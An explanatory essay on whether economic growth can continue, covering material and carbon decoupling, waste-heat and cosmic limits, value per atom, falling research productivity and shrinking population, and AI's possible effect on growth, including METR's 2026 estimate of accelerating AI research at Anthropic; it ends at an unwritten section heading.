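Economic output can separate more fully from carbon emissions than from material use, because carbon dioxide is only a by-product. A household that switches from coal to solar electricity can get the same light with almost no emissions. Any rebound in its electricity use also adds few emissions, since the electricity is clean. Builders can use thinner walls, timber instead of concrete, or recycled steel, but they can't build a house without materials.

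Cutting carbon emissions can increase mining for particular metals, because clean energy technologies need them. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) projects that demand for critical minerals will almost double by 2040 under governments' stated policies, and that lithium demand will more than triple. Demand for nickel, graphite and rare earths would grow by 50% to 90%, mostly for energy technologies such as electric vehicles.

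Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries would reduce the total weight of materials people extract, because a power station burns its coal once while a solar panel lasts for decades. Panels and batteries need far less material by weight than the fuel they replace, even counting the ore mined to make them. But if people stopped extracting fossil fuels altogether and used everything else as before, total material use would fall by only about 15%, their current share. At its average growth rate since 1970, it would return to its old level in about seven years.

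About half of total material use is sand, gravel and other minerals, mostly for construction. Demand for these may level off once a country has built most of its roads and housing. China's cement output has fallen by about a quarter since 2020, although a property slump caused much of that drop. India and many African countries still have most of their building to do.

Tonnage is also a crude measure of harm. A ton of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming wherever people emit it, but a ton of gravel from a quarry does much less damage than a ton of gold ore processed with mercury. World material use could rise while the damage from it falls, if mines became cleaner and most of the increase were gravel. It could also fall while the damage rises, if miners turned to poorer ores in rainforests. A rise in material use is therefore less clearly harmful than a similar rise in emissions.

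## What limits do physics and the size of the universe set on growth?

Solar panels can replace coal, but all energy use produces heat, whatever the technology. Physical limits of this kind apply to every possible economy. They are also much looser than the limits set by oil supplies or carbon budgets, so the dispute is about how many centuries or millennia of growth they allow, and whether they limit GDP at all.

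### Energy growth and waste heat

People use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy (2022) extrapolates that figure at 2.3% a year, a rate he chose because it is close to the past century's average and multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. At that rate, energy use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 400 years, and the Sun's entire output in about 1,300. It would exceed the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy 1,100 years after that, although light needs 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Murphy uses the calculation to show that a seemingly modest growth rate becomes absurd within a few centuries, not to forecast energy use.

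Heat would cause trouble on Earth even if the supply of energy were unlimited. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it passes through a car engine, a lamp or a computer, and the planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square meter of a surface at temperature T (in kelvins, which count from absolute zero) radiates σT^4 watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10^−8. Earth's temperature is steady when radiation balances the incoming heat:

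σT^4 = S(1 − A)/4 + Q

S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square meter, and A is the share that Earth reflects, about 0.29. S is divided by 4 because Earth catches sunlight over the area of a disc but radiates from its whole surface, which has four times the area. Q is the heat from human energy use.

Without human energy use (Q), Earth absorbs and radiates 240 watts per square meter, which corresponds to a temperature (T) of 255 kelvins, or −18°C. Greenhouse gases add about 33 degrees, bringing the average surface temperature to 15°C. If they kept adding the same amount, the surface would reach the boiling point of water, 373 kelvins, when T reached 340. At that temperature Earth radiates 758 watts per square meter, and human energy use would have to supply 517 of them. It now supplies about 0.035, so it would have to grow nearly 15,000-fold, which takes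 just over 400 years at 2.3% a year.

Life would become very difficult long before that. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) use a similar equation and compare today's waste heat, about 0.04 watts per square meter, with the 2.7 watts that added greenhouse gases trap. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, waste heat would match that greenhouse effect in about 180 years, even if people had stopped burning fossil fuels. By their formula, waste heat would warm the planet by 1°C after about 190 years and by 10°C after about 290. They conclude that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years even if energy use grew by only 1% a year.

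Some sources of energy add less heat to the planet than others. Wind and falling water would have warmed it anyway, so using them adds nothing directly. Solar panels add heat only if they are darker than whatever they cover. A panel that reflects 10% of sunlight, on desert that reflected 30%, absorbs an extra fifth of the sunlight that hits it. That extra heat is about equal to the electricity the panel delivers. On dark ocean, the panel would add almost none. But if energy use kept growing exponentially, people would use up all of Earth's sunlight at about the same time as fusion or fossil energy would boil the oceans, so renewable energy would barely postpone the end of exponential growth. Moving industry into space would postpone it for longer.

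The growth rate matters much more than the choice of energy source. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that heat from human activity would rival the Sun's within 200 years at the growth rate then, and a similar projection from 1975 assumed growth of 7% a year. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), the first version of Murphy's argument, gives 2.9% as the typical rate for the United States since 1650. Growth in world energy demand has since slowed to an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 165 years instead of 100, and Murphy's estimate of four centuries becomes nearly seven.

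Energy use may also stop growing on its own. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) treats the energy of stars as an upper limit on use, not a forecast, and compares it with ten imagined scenarios for the next thousand years. In two of them, people use less energy than today. In seven, they use up to about 33 times as much, which is average growth of at most 0.35% a year. In the tenth, growth is close to 1% a year. The scenarios are not predictions, but they show that people could settle other planets without energy use growing as it does in Murphy's extrapolation.

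### The time to each limit

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put these limits into one formula:

t = k/r

Here t is the number of years until growth reaches a limit, r is the growth rate of energy use, and k measures how far away the limit is. If a limit is M times present energy use, k is the natural logarithm of M. Sunlight on Earth is about 8,600 times present energy use, so k for that limit is 9.1.

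The oceans' largest fuel supply is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors might one day burn. At today's rate of energy use, it would last 25 billion years, much longer than the Sun. If energy use grew 3% a year, the deuterium would last only 680 years, by the same depletion formula used for minerals. Waste heat from that growth would boil the oceans well before then.

The speed of light sets the last limit. Suppose a civilization uses all the starlight within a sphere around the Sun. The energy in the sphere rises with the cube of its radius, so energy growth of 3% a year requires the radius to grow by 1% a year. Once the radius passes 100 light-years, 1% of it is more than a light-year, so the edge would have to move faster than light. Starting the expansion long before the energy is needed would help only a little.

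The table gives the years to each limit. The column for 1.4% applies their method to the average growth of the past decade.

| Limit | k | 1% growth | 1.4% | 3% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 650 | 303 | 61 |
| Surface at boiling point | 10 | 1,000 | 710 | 333 | 67 |
| Ocean deuterium used up | 19–22 | 1,930 | 1,410 | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's full output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 2,190 | 1,020 | 204 |
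| Expansion at light speed | 36–44 | 4,360 | 3,040 | 1,340 | 237 |

Mistakes about the size of a limit make little difference to how long growth takes to reach it. For example, the boiling-point figure seems to start from −18°C, Earth's temperature without greenhouse gases. Starting from 15°C lowers k from 10 to about 9.3, which shortens the 1,000 years at 1% growth to about 930. Mistakes in the growth rate matter more because the time is inversely proportional to it, and the last column depends on a very doubtful growth rate.

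### Does AI make the limits urgent?

Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15% from the recent growth of AI's electricity use. They estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expect it to use as much as everything else combined by about 2050. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives the same 1.5%, but for all data centers, including those that run ordinary websites and business software. Together, data centers used 415 terawatt-hours, about a quarter of a percent of the energy total from which the table starts.

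The surface would reach boiling point in 67 years only if the energy used by cars, furnaces and heating also started growing at 15% a year immediately. If data centers' electricity use grew that fast and all other energy use stayed level, it would take about 107 years. Data centers would by then use about nine million times as much electricity as in 2024.

Nothing in the recent record suggests that data centers' energy use can grow 15% a year for a century. After fifty years at that rate, they would use about three times as much energy as the whole world uses now. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $26 trillion a year, more than a fifth of today's world output. Paying for that much energy would require a vastly larger economy. AI might bring one about by speeding up growth generally, but the expansion of a small industry is not evidence that it will.

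Electricity use can grow fast in the shorter term. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those focused on AI used 50% more. It projects that total data center use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030, to 950 terawatt-hours, or about 3% of world electricity, and says growth after 2030 could be higher than expected. The IEA's earlier analysis projected that growth would fall below 5% a year between 2030 and 2035 in its main case.

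In recent years, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, but newer uses such as video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. The IEA also estimates that extra economic growth from AI would raise total energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035.

Nachtrieb and Smith list forces that could slow AI's growth, including expensive electricity, more efficient computing and a shortage of human-written text for training. Their model leaves these out because it takes the growth rate as given. It also assumes that fusion plants run until the deuterium is gone in 2200, about seventy years after the surface would be boiling according to their waste-heat formula. The formula t = k/r is sound, but its result for a given r is reliable only if there is good reason to expect that growth rate to last.

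### Could GDP grow on constant energy?

If energy use levels off at some safe rate, GDP could still rise for a while as people get more value from each unit of energy. Murphy points out, however, that this improvement has so far closely matched that of appliances, lighting and vehicles, whose efficiency has a ceiling. Electric motors already turn 80% to 90% of their electricity into motion. LED lamps are ten times as efficient as the old filament bulbs and reach about a third of the theoretical maximum for white light. At the past rate of about 1% a year, a threefold improvement would take 110 years, after which efficiency could no longer add to growth.

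After that, growth would have to come from activities that need hardly any extra energy or material, such as counseling or trade in fine art. Murphy imagines an economy in which physical goods make up half of output when they stop growing, while total output keeps growing by 2.3% a year. Physical goods would be 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would become almost free, although nobody can live without them and their supply is limited. Murphy finds this absurd, because one person could then afford to buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that physical goods must keep some minimum share of the economy, and that total output stops growing when their share falls to that minimum.

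If the share starts at 50% and can't fall below f, output can grow by at most a factor of 0.5/f. Murphy's example uses a minimum of 25%, so output can only double, which takes 30 years. He admits the 25% is arbitrary. A minimum of 1% would allow a fiftyfold increase over 170 years.

Essential goods can be very cheap when they are plentiful. Tap water costs most people in rich countries a tiny share of their income, and farming is about 1% of the American economy. But food became cheap because farmers kept producing more of it, whereas Murphy describes a fixed supply. Whether a fixed supply would be cheap depends on how much more of it people wanted.

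More seriously, a minimum share would not stop real GDP from growing. Suppose physical goods always take 25% of spending and their quantity never changes, while services improve or multiply by 3% a year. Real GDP then grows by 2.25% a year, because its growth rate is roughly the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of spending. Physical goods become steadily more expensive compared with services, but people still get more services every year. Murphy's conclusion also depends on the assumption that services can't keep improving without more energy.

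He would be closer to right if physical goods took a growing share of spending as they became relatively scarce. With that share at 90%, the same 3% improvement in services would raise GDP by only 0.3% a year. The share would grow in this way if the elasticity of substitution were low, and most estimates for energy are below 1. But those estimates come from economies that use energy mainly to move, heat and make things, so they are weak evidence about an economy that is almost all services.

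Economists who reject Murphy's conclusion usually start from the definition of GDP. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter", and he saw no reason why growth could not continue forever in virtual worlds. Anders Sandberg argues more narrowly on the podcast Clearer Thinking that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for sorting atoms, which both mining and recycling do, but that no such minimum is known for services, which make up most of the economy.

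Virtual worlds need computers, and computation has physical limits. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could be at most about 10^40 times as powerful as those of his day. If computing power doubled every two years, it would reach that limit in about 250 years. If an economy's value rose in proportion to its computing power, the same improvement could sustain growth of 2% a year for about 4,650 years.

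### More economies than atoms

Over several thousand years, the limit on growth would depend on how much value people could get from each atom. The economist Robin Hanson argued in his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Limits To Growth* that current growth rates can't last another ten thousand years. An economy that doubled every 15 years for that long would grow by a factor of 10^200. The galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

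Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assumes slower growth of 2% a year. After 8,200 years, output would be about 3 × 10^70 times what it is now, or three of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. At 3%, this would take about 5,500 years. Most of those atoms would be out of reach, since nobody can travel more than 8,200 light-years in 8,200 years, but at 2% growth even a tenfold error in the number of atoms changes the date by only about 116 years.

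Comparing the growth factor with the number of atoms helps us consider how valuable an arrangement of matter could be. Passing that number has no special significance in itself, because dollars and atoms are different units. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky imagines a person whose every second is worth as much as the whole world's output for a year, then replaces every atom in the galaxy with such a person. At 2% annual growth, the economy would pass even that total in about 9,000 years. He grants that this doesn't mathematically prove such growth impossible, but he sees no reason to expect a trend that is only two centuries old to last another hundred centuries.

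Hanson and Caplan argued about whether a virtual world could be that valuable. In a second post on Econlib, Caplan imagined a universe whose only inhabitant is a god inside a perfect simulation, and asked why that person's standard of living should not count as infinitely higher than ours. Hanson replied that if a life really were 10^140 times better than bare subsistence, even a fairly cautious poor person should turn down today's average income for a gamble that delivers that life only if 69 ten-sided dice all come up one. He thinks no experience could be good enough to make a human being take that bet.

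Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, rejects the whole comparison in Marginal Revolution's *Eternal economic growth and Effective Altruism*. He argues, among other things, that growth may use less material and energy over time, as much growth already does. This weakens the argument that limited energy will stop growth, but Hanson and Karnofsky already allow for such growth, since they ask how far value per atom can rise.

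His other main reply is that real GDP comparisons are meaningful only between fairly similar societies. Beverly Hills is much richer than a Stone Age band, but we can't say exactly how many times richer. Statisticians measure long-run growth by linking many comparisons between neighboring years, but nobody ever chooses between the first year and the last. Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world at the time, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap course of antibiotics, not yet available at any price, could probably have cured.

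If Cowen is right, an economy could record 2% growth for thousands of years without anyone's life becoming 10^70 times better, and Hanson's dice would not refute this. Karnofsky explicitly means growth in everything that makes output valuable, so he would say that such an economy only appeared to be growing. Cowen's point also weakens the case for endless growth, because a growth rate that means little when comparing very different worlds can't show that people in the distant future are still getting richer at the old rate. Cowen accepts that he has not proved eternal growth possible, and adds that the world will probably end before any limit of this kind matters.

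### Is value finite?

The philosopher Toby Ord raised different doubts in a 2009 reply to Hanson. Physicists generally believe that a region of space can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, but this is a conjecture. If it is true, there is a best state and so there may be a maximum value, but nobody knows how large it is or how fast it rises with the size of the region. Some arrangement of matter might even have infinite value.

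Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, try to determine the limits on growth in any universe that obeys known physics. They first consider economic output, which at 2% annual growth would increase by a factor of 10^860 in 100,000 years, roughly the time needed to settle the galaxy. They then calculate the growth rate that extremely generous assumptions would allow. If people immediately turned all the galaxy's mass into human beings, and each person produced as much every year as the whole world does now, the return on today's wealth over that period would be about 0.1% a year. If each person produced 10^100 dollars' worth a year, the return would still be only 0.3%.

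Even if a civilization expanded at the speed of light, the amount of matter within its reach would grow only with the cube of time. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that in the long run the economy can grow no faster than that. At that limit, the annual growth rate would be 3/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began, or 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000. Output would keep rising while its growth rate fell toward zero, so this growth would be neither exponential nor a plateau.

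Sandberg and Manheim's more general argument covers everything that people might care about, not only what they buy. People choose by ranking possible states of the world, and if the number of reachable states is finite, the best is only finitely many steps above the worst. To measure how much better the best state is, they look at gambles, as Hanson does. An outcome has unlimited value only if someone would give up a sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of it, and they argue that a physical brain can't make decisions that way. They accept that new physics could overturn this argument, but note that past discoveries, such as the speed of light, have tended to add limits.

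Even if value has a finite maximum, that maximum could be extremely far away. One calculation finds that the galaxy could store at most about 10^134 bits of information, enough to write down a number with 3 × 10^133 digits. If value could rise that high, growth of 2% a year would take more than 10^135 years to reach the maximum. The cubic limit on growth therefore depends on the further assumption that a given amount of matter can yield only so much value, which Ord doubts. The number of possible arrangements rises exponentially with the number of atoms, so value could in principle rise much faster than the amount of matter. But it would have to keep doing so for thousands of years, in ways that people really cared about, and nobody has described how.

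If energy use keeps growing exponentially at the rates of the past century, that growth must end within a few thousand years, or within about a thousand if people stay on Earth. Economic growth of 2% or more a year probably has to end within ten thousand years, which is less time than people have been farming, unless economic value can become almost completely independent of the amount of matter used.

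None of this comes close to limiting growth this century. Even if energy use grew by 2.3% a year until 2100, it would reach only about 100 terawatts, less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the waste heat would warm the surface by about 0.06°C. Murphy himself thinks energy use is more likely to peak within decades because of the decline of fossil fuels. That forecast depends on how quickly people can build replacements, which thermodynamics does not determine.

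## Could growth slow for lack of people and ideas, or accelerate through AI?

Growth could stop this century even with plenty of energy and materials. In the long run, output per person rises mainly because people find better ways to do things, and world population may start shrinking within decades, leaving fewer people to find them. AI could replace the missing researchers, or it could make growth much faster than it has ever been.

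### Why steady growth needs more researchers

The models of substitution in the 1970s simply assumed a rate of technological progress. In 1995 Charles Jones, now an economist at Stanford University, published an equation for where that progress comes from:

dA/dt = cLA^p

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent p measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is positive if past discoveries help researchers make new ones, and negative if researchers make the easy discoveries first, so that later ones are harder.

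Earlier models had set p equal to 1, so that a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage, and more researchers would make it grow faster. Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen about fivefold since 1950, but growth had not sped up. He concluded that p must be below 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

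g = cL/A^(1 − p)

As A rises, the denominator rises too. The growth rate can stay constant only if L rises just as fast, which means that

g = n/(1 − p)

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If that number stops growing, people keep making discoveries, but the percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in 2020 in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity in each field by dividing its growth rate by its number of researchers. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, a 2023 essay from the American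 think tank FAI, cites their finding that research productivity across the whole US economy halves every 13 years.

The figure for the whole economy is better evidence than Moore's law, because a single field can run out of discoveries while new fields open up. It may still exaggerate how much harder ideas are to find, since some of the decline in research productivity could come from paperwork or duplicated effort. Whatever the cause, the United States has had to double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of 5.3% a year, to keep growth steady. FAI gives 0.32 as Bloom and colleagues' estimate of the return on research, which corresponds to 1/(1 − p) in Jones's equation. Using that estimate, research effort growing at 5.3% a year would produce technological progress of 1.7% a year.

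### Gordon's great inventions and Philippon's straight line

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon used history to explain why growth had slowed. Between 1870 and 1970, Americans got electric light, running water, cars and antibiotics. Many of these changes can happen only once. Passenger travel, for example, went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet by 1958 and has barely sped up since. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and only about a third as fast afterwards.

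Gordon also listed headwinds such as an aging population and education levels that had nearly stopped rising. He forecast that US output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year until 2040. It has grown by closer to 2% a year since 2019, so his forecast has so far looked too low. His account of the past is more reliable than his predictions, because someone listing promising inventions in 1870 would have missed most of those that mattered.

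Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, thinks economists have misread the slowdown. In a passage that FAI quotes, he argues that productivity has always grown by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If productivity rises each year by 2% of its starting level, it grows by 2% at first, by 1% once it has doubled after 50 years, and by 0.67% once it has tripled after a century. With exponential growth of 2% a year, it would be about seven times its starting level after a century.

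Philippon finds only one break in the yearly additions to US productivity over 130 years, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity. He finds two breaks in British output per person between 1600 and 1914, one in the late seventeenth century and one around 1830. Exponential trends fit less well because growth rates keep changing.

If he is right, the falling growth rate since 1973 is no sign that anything has gone wrong. But each break in his series made the yearly additions larger, and we can't predict the next break from a linear trend. In its essay, FAI expects AI to cause one. His pattern also doesn't explain what keeps the additions coming. In Jones's equation, they depend on the number of researchers.

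### A shrinking population

In 2024, the United Nations projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026) links the peak to smaller families, since women now have on average about one child fewer than in 1990. Some researchers think the projection is already too high.

In August, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University published a paper on the economics of a shrinking world population. They estimate that women worldwide now have about 2.2 children on average, or fewer, according to the Chinese news report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (红星新闻, 2026). That may already be below the replacement level, at which each generation is as large as the last. This level is about 2.1 in countries where few children die and slightly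 higher for the world as a whole. Population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement because many young people have yet to have children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at 9 billion in 2056.

They also found that fertility was still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting halt in any. Low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж*, citing the US Census Bureau, lists China, India, Bangladesh, Mexico and Vietnam among the countries below replacement. Yet the Bureau projects about 10.2 billion people in 2060, over a billion more than the peak Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect in 2056. The timing is therefore very uncertain, but population growth slows sharply in all three projections.

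If women had 1.5 children each and the replacement rate stayed at 2.1, each generation would be about 29% smaller than the last, and the population would shrink by roughly 1.1% a year. Over three centuries, it would fall from 9 billion to about 300 million.

Jones showed in 2022 that if the number of researchers shrinks at a constant rate, the total research they will ever do is finite. If the decline is 1% a year, that total equals 100 years of work by today's researchers. Technology therefore approaches a ceiling, and living standards stagnate while the population shrinks toward zero. Jones called this outcome the Empty Planet. The table uses his equation, with 1/(1 − p) at 0.32 and technology initially improving by 1.7% a year.

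| Number of researchers | Technology after 50 years (today = 1) | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5.3% a year | 2.3 | 5.5 | 30 |
| Stays constant | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Most of the loss occurs because the number of researchers stops growing. Whether that number then stays level or shrinks has much less effect on living standards, at least for a century, but it has a large effect on total output. If output per person rises in step with technology and population shrinks by 1% a year, total output peaks after about 11 years and is less than a quarter of today's after two centuries. An economy can therefore grow and then decline for a long time without running short of any resource and without anyone becoming poorer.

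Jones also found that a society can wait too long to respond. If it adopts good policies early enough, people have enough children for population and living standards to keep growing. After a long delay, even the best available policy may lead to the Empty Planet.

Several things could soften or delay this result. Just over one in a thousand people worldwide is a researcher, so the number of researchers could rise for a long time while population falls. Jones estimated in 2002 that more education and a larger share of people in research explained 80% of recent US growth. But this source of growth is also limited. If the number of researchers grew by 5.3% a year while population stayed constant, their share would rise tenfold in 44 years. A country with a shrinking population can also use ideas from abroad, as Japan does, though the world as a whole cannot. And birth rates could recover, since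 nothing requires them to stay below replacement.

### Growth has accelerated before

The long record of world output gives a more optimistic picture than the last fifty years. Robin Hanson argued in 2000 that the economy had passed through three modes of steady growth. Output doubled roughly every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Each change of mode made growth 60 to 250 times faster. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two earlier jumps are very little evidence for a third, and Hanson himself called the suggestion weak.

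David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a smooth curve to the same history in 2020. Leaving out the random shocks that he included, his equation has the form

dY/dt = aY^(1 + B)

Growth is exponential if B is zero. If B is positive, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and output becomes infinite after 1/(Br) years, where r is the current growth rate. If B is 0.5, the growth rate doubles each time output quadruples, and the output of an economy now growing at 3% a year would become infinite in 67 years. Roodman's fit to output since 10,000 BCE gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He did not expect this to happen, but took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests.

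The curve has a plausible explanation. For most of history, better technology produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people found more ideas. In Jones's equation, L then rises with A, so growth can speed up even if p is well below 1. This feedback ended when people in richer societies began to have fewer children.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford University, argued in 2020 that estimates of ancient population are mostly guesswork. Estimates of ancient output multiply those guesses by an income assumed to be close to subsistence. With so few reliable figures, it is hard to tell whether growth accelerated smoothly over twelve thousand years or stayed slow for long periods and then jumped at the Industrial Revolution. If the jump had its own causes, earlier growth is little guide to whether another is coming. The most recent data, which are also the best, fit Roodman's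 curve badly. His equation requires growth to speed up as the economy gets larger, but growth has slowed since 1973 while the economy has become several times larger.

### How AI could restore the loop

AI that does research would add a new term to Jones's equation:

dA/dt = c(L + M)A^p

Smith reports that Jones, in a 2024 talk on how slower population growth will limit economic growth, described AI scientists as the only way to avoid this limit. Building a computer takes much less time than raising a scientist. If the amount of research AI does, measured as the equivalent number of human researchers, grew by 5.3% a year, it could eventually sustain the present rate of technological progress with no human researchers. If it grew by 25% a year, technology would eventually improve by about 8% a year.

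For growth to keep accelerating, the extra output also has to fund more AI. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined this case in 2023, asking whether AI could cause "explosive" growth of 30% a year, which would double output in under three years. Suppose machines and AI together can do all work, and doubling their number multiplies output by 2^α if technology stays the same. If research effort also doubles, technology eventually improves by a factor of 2^0.32, so output is multiplied by 2^(α + 0.32) in total. Growth accelerates if this factor exceeds 2, so α only has to be above 0.68.

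FAI's essay replies that the 0.32 comes from past research by people and will probably fall toward zero as AI researchers multiply. This doubt is fair, because no economy has ever increased its research effort a thousandfold in a few years. The essay also objects that people would have to buy all this output, and that owners who kept reinvesting their income would end up with unwanted factories and empty cities. Demand probably limits growth less than the essay suggests, since China has invested around 40% of its output for two decades while growing quickly.

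A more serious problem is that AI may not be able to do all the work. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth would then be limited by the tasks that are essential but hard to speed up. Computers already do arithmetic billions of times faster than people, but a drug company testing a treatment still has to wait to see whether patients recover.

How much such tasks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI takes over half of the work and can do unlimited amounts of it, and the elasticity between the two halves is 0.25. If people do no more of the remaining work than before, output rises by only 26%. If everyone whom AI replaces moves to the remaining work, output rises to about 2.5 times its original level. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has discussed the extreme case in which nothing can substitute for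 the slow tasks. If they take up half of people's time, even instant coding can at most double output. Larger gains require AI to take over the slow tasks too, and the maximum gain rises as the share of work left to people shrinks.

### Evidence from 2026

Research on AI itself is the first place to look for the loop. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's eleven-week investigation this year into whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training is not the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about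 80% of the speedup. AI still can't, on its own, make major contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

Forecasters had mostly expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.) Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

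The main measurement is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other ways of analyzing the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Such an index also has no fixed relation to economic value. A doubling of its pace is good evidence that AI speeds up some research, but it does not mean the economy will grow twice as fast.

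In software, much of the gain from doing a task faster can be lost before a product is finished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows the developers' activity after they had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

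| Stage of production | Activity with AI (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

The pattern implies an elasticity of about 0.25, the value used in the example above, between what AI produces and the human work that follows. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the team studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months rose in none of them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck at 718 companies. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

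These studies measure how firms worked while the tools were still new. AI may also take over code review, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues also had no data on software that companies write for their own use, which may account for some of the gains.

Outside software, many of the slow steps involve institutions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests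 of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the AI agents' papers. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so the two findings are compatible. But institutions can change, and companies and countries would gain more from removing bottlenecks as AI improved.

Forecasts of AI's effect on GDP differ widely. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 papers that use the same formula. Both calculate the productivity gain by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks and cut their cost by 14.4%, for a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed higher values and got about 0.68 percentage points every year, roughly ten times as much.

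Both forecasts predate agents that can do a day's work alone, so their inputs are probably too low now. The formula also counts only savings on existing tasks and leaves out new products and faster research, which could make growth accelerate. But world output is still growing by about 3.1% a year, with no visible acceleration yet. Even Aghion and Bunel's estimate would raise that only to about 3.8%, far below 30%.

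Explosive growth would reach the physical limits much sooner. If energy use rose by 30% a year along with output, waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in under 40 years. At the past century's growth rate, this would take about four centuries. Growth of 30% a year could last only a few decades on Earth, unless output decoupled from energy use far more than it ever has.

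## Can an economy stop growing without collapsing?

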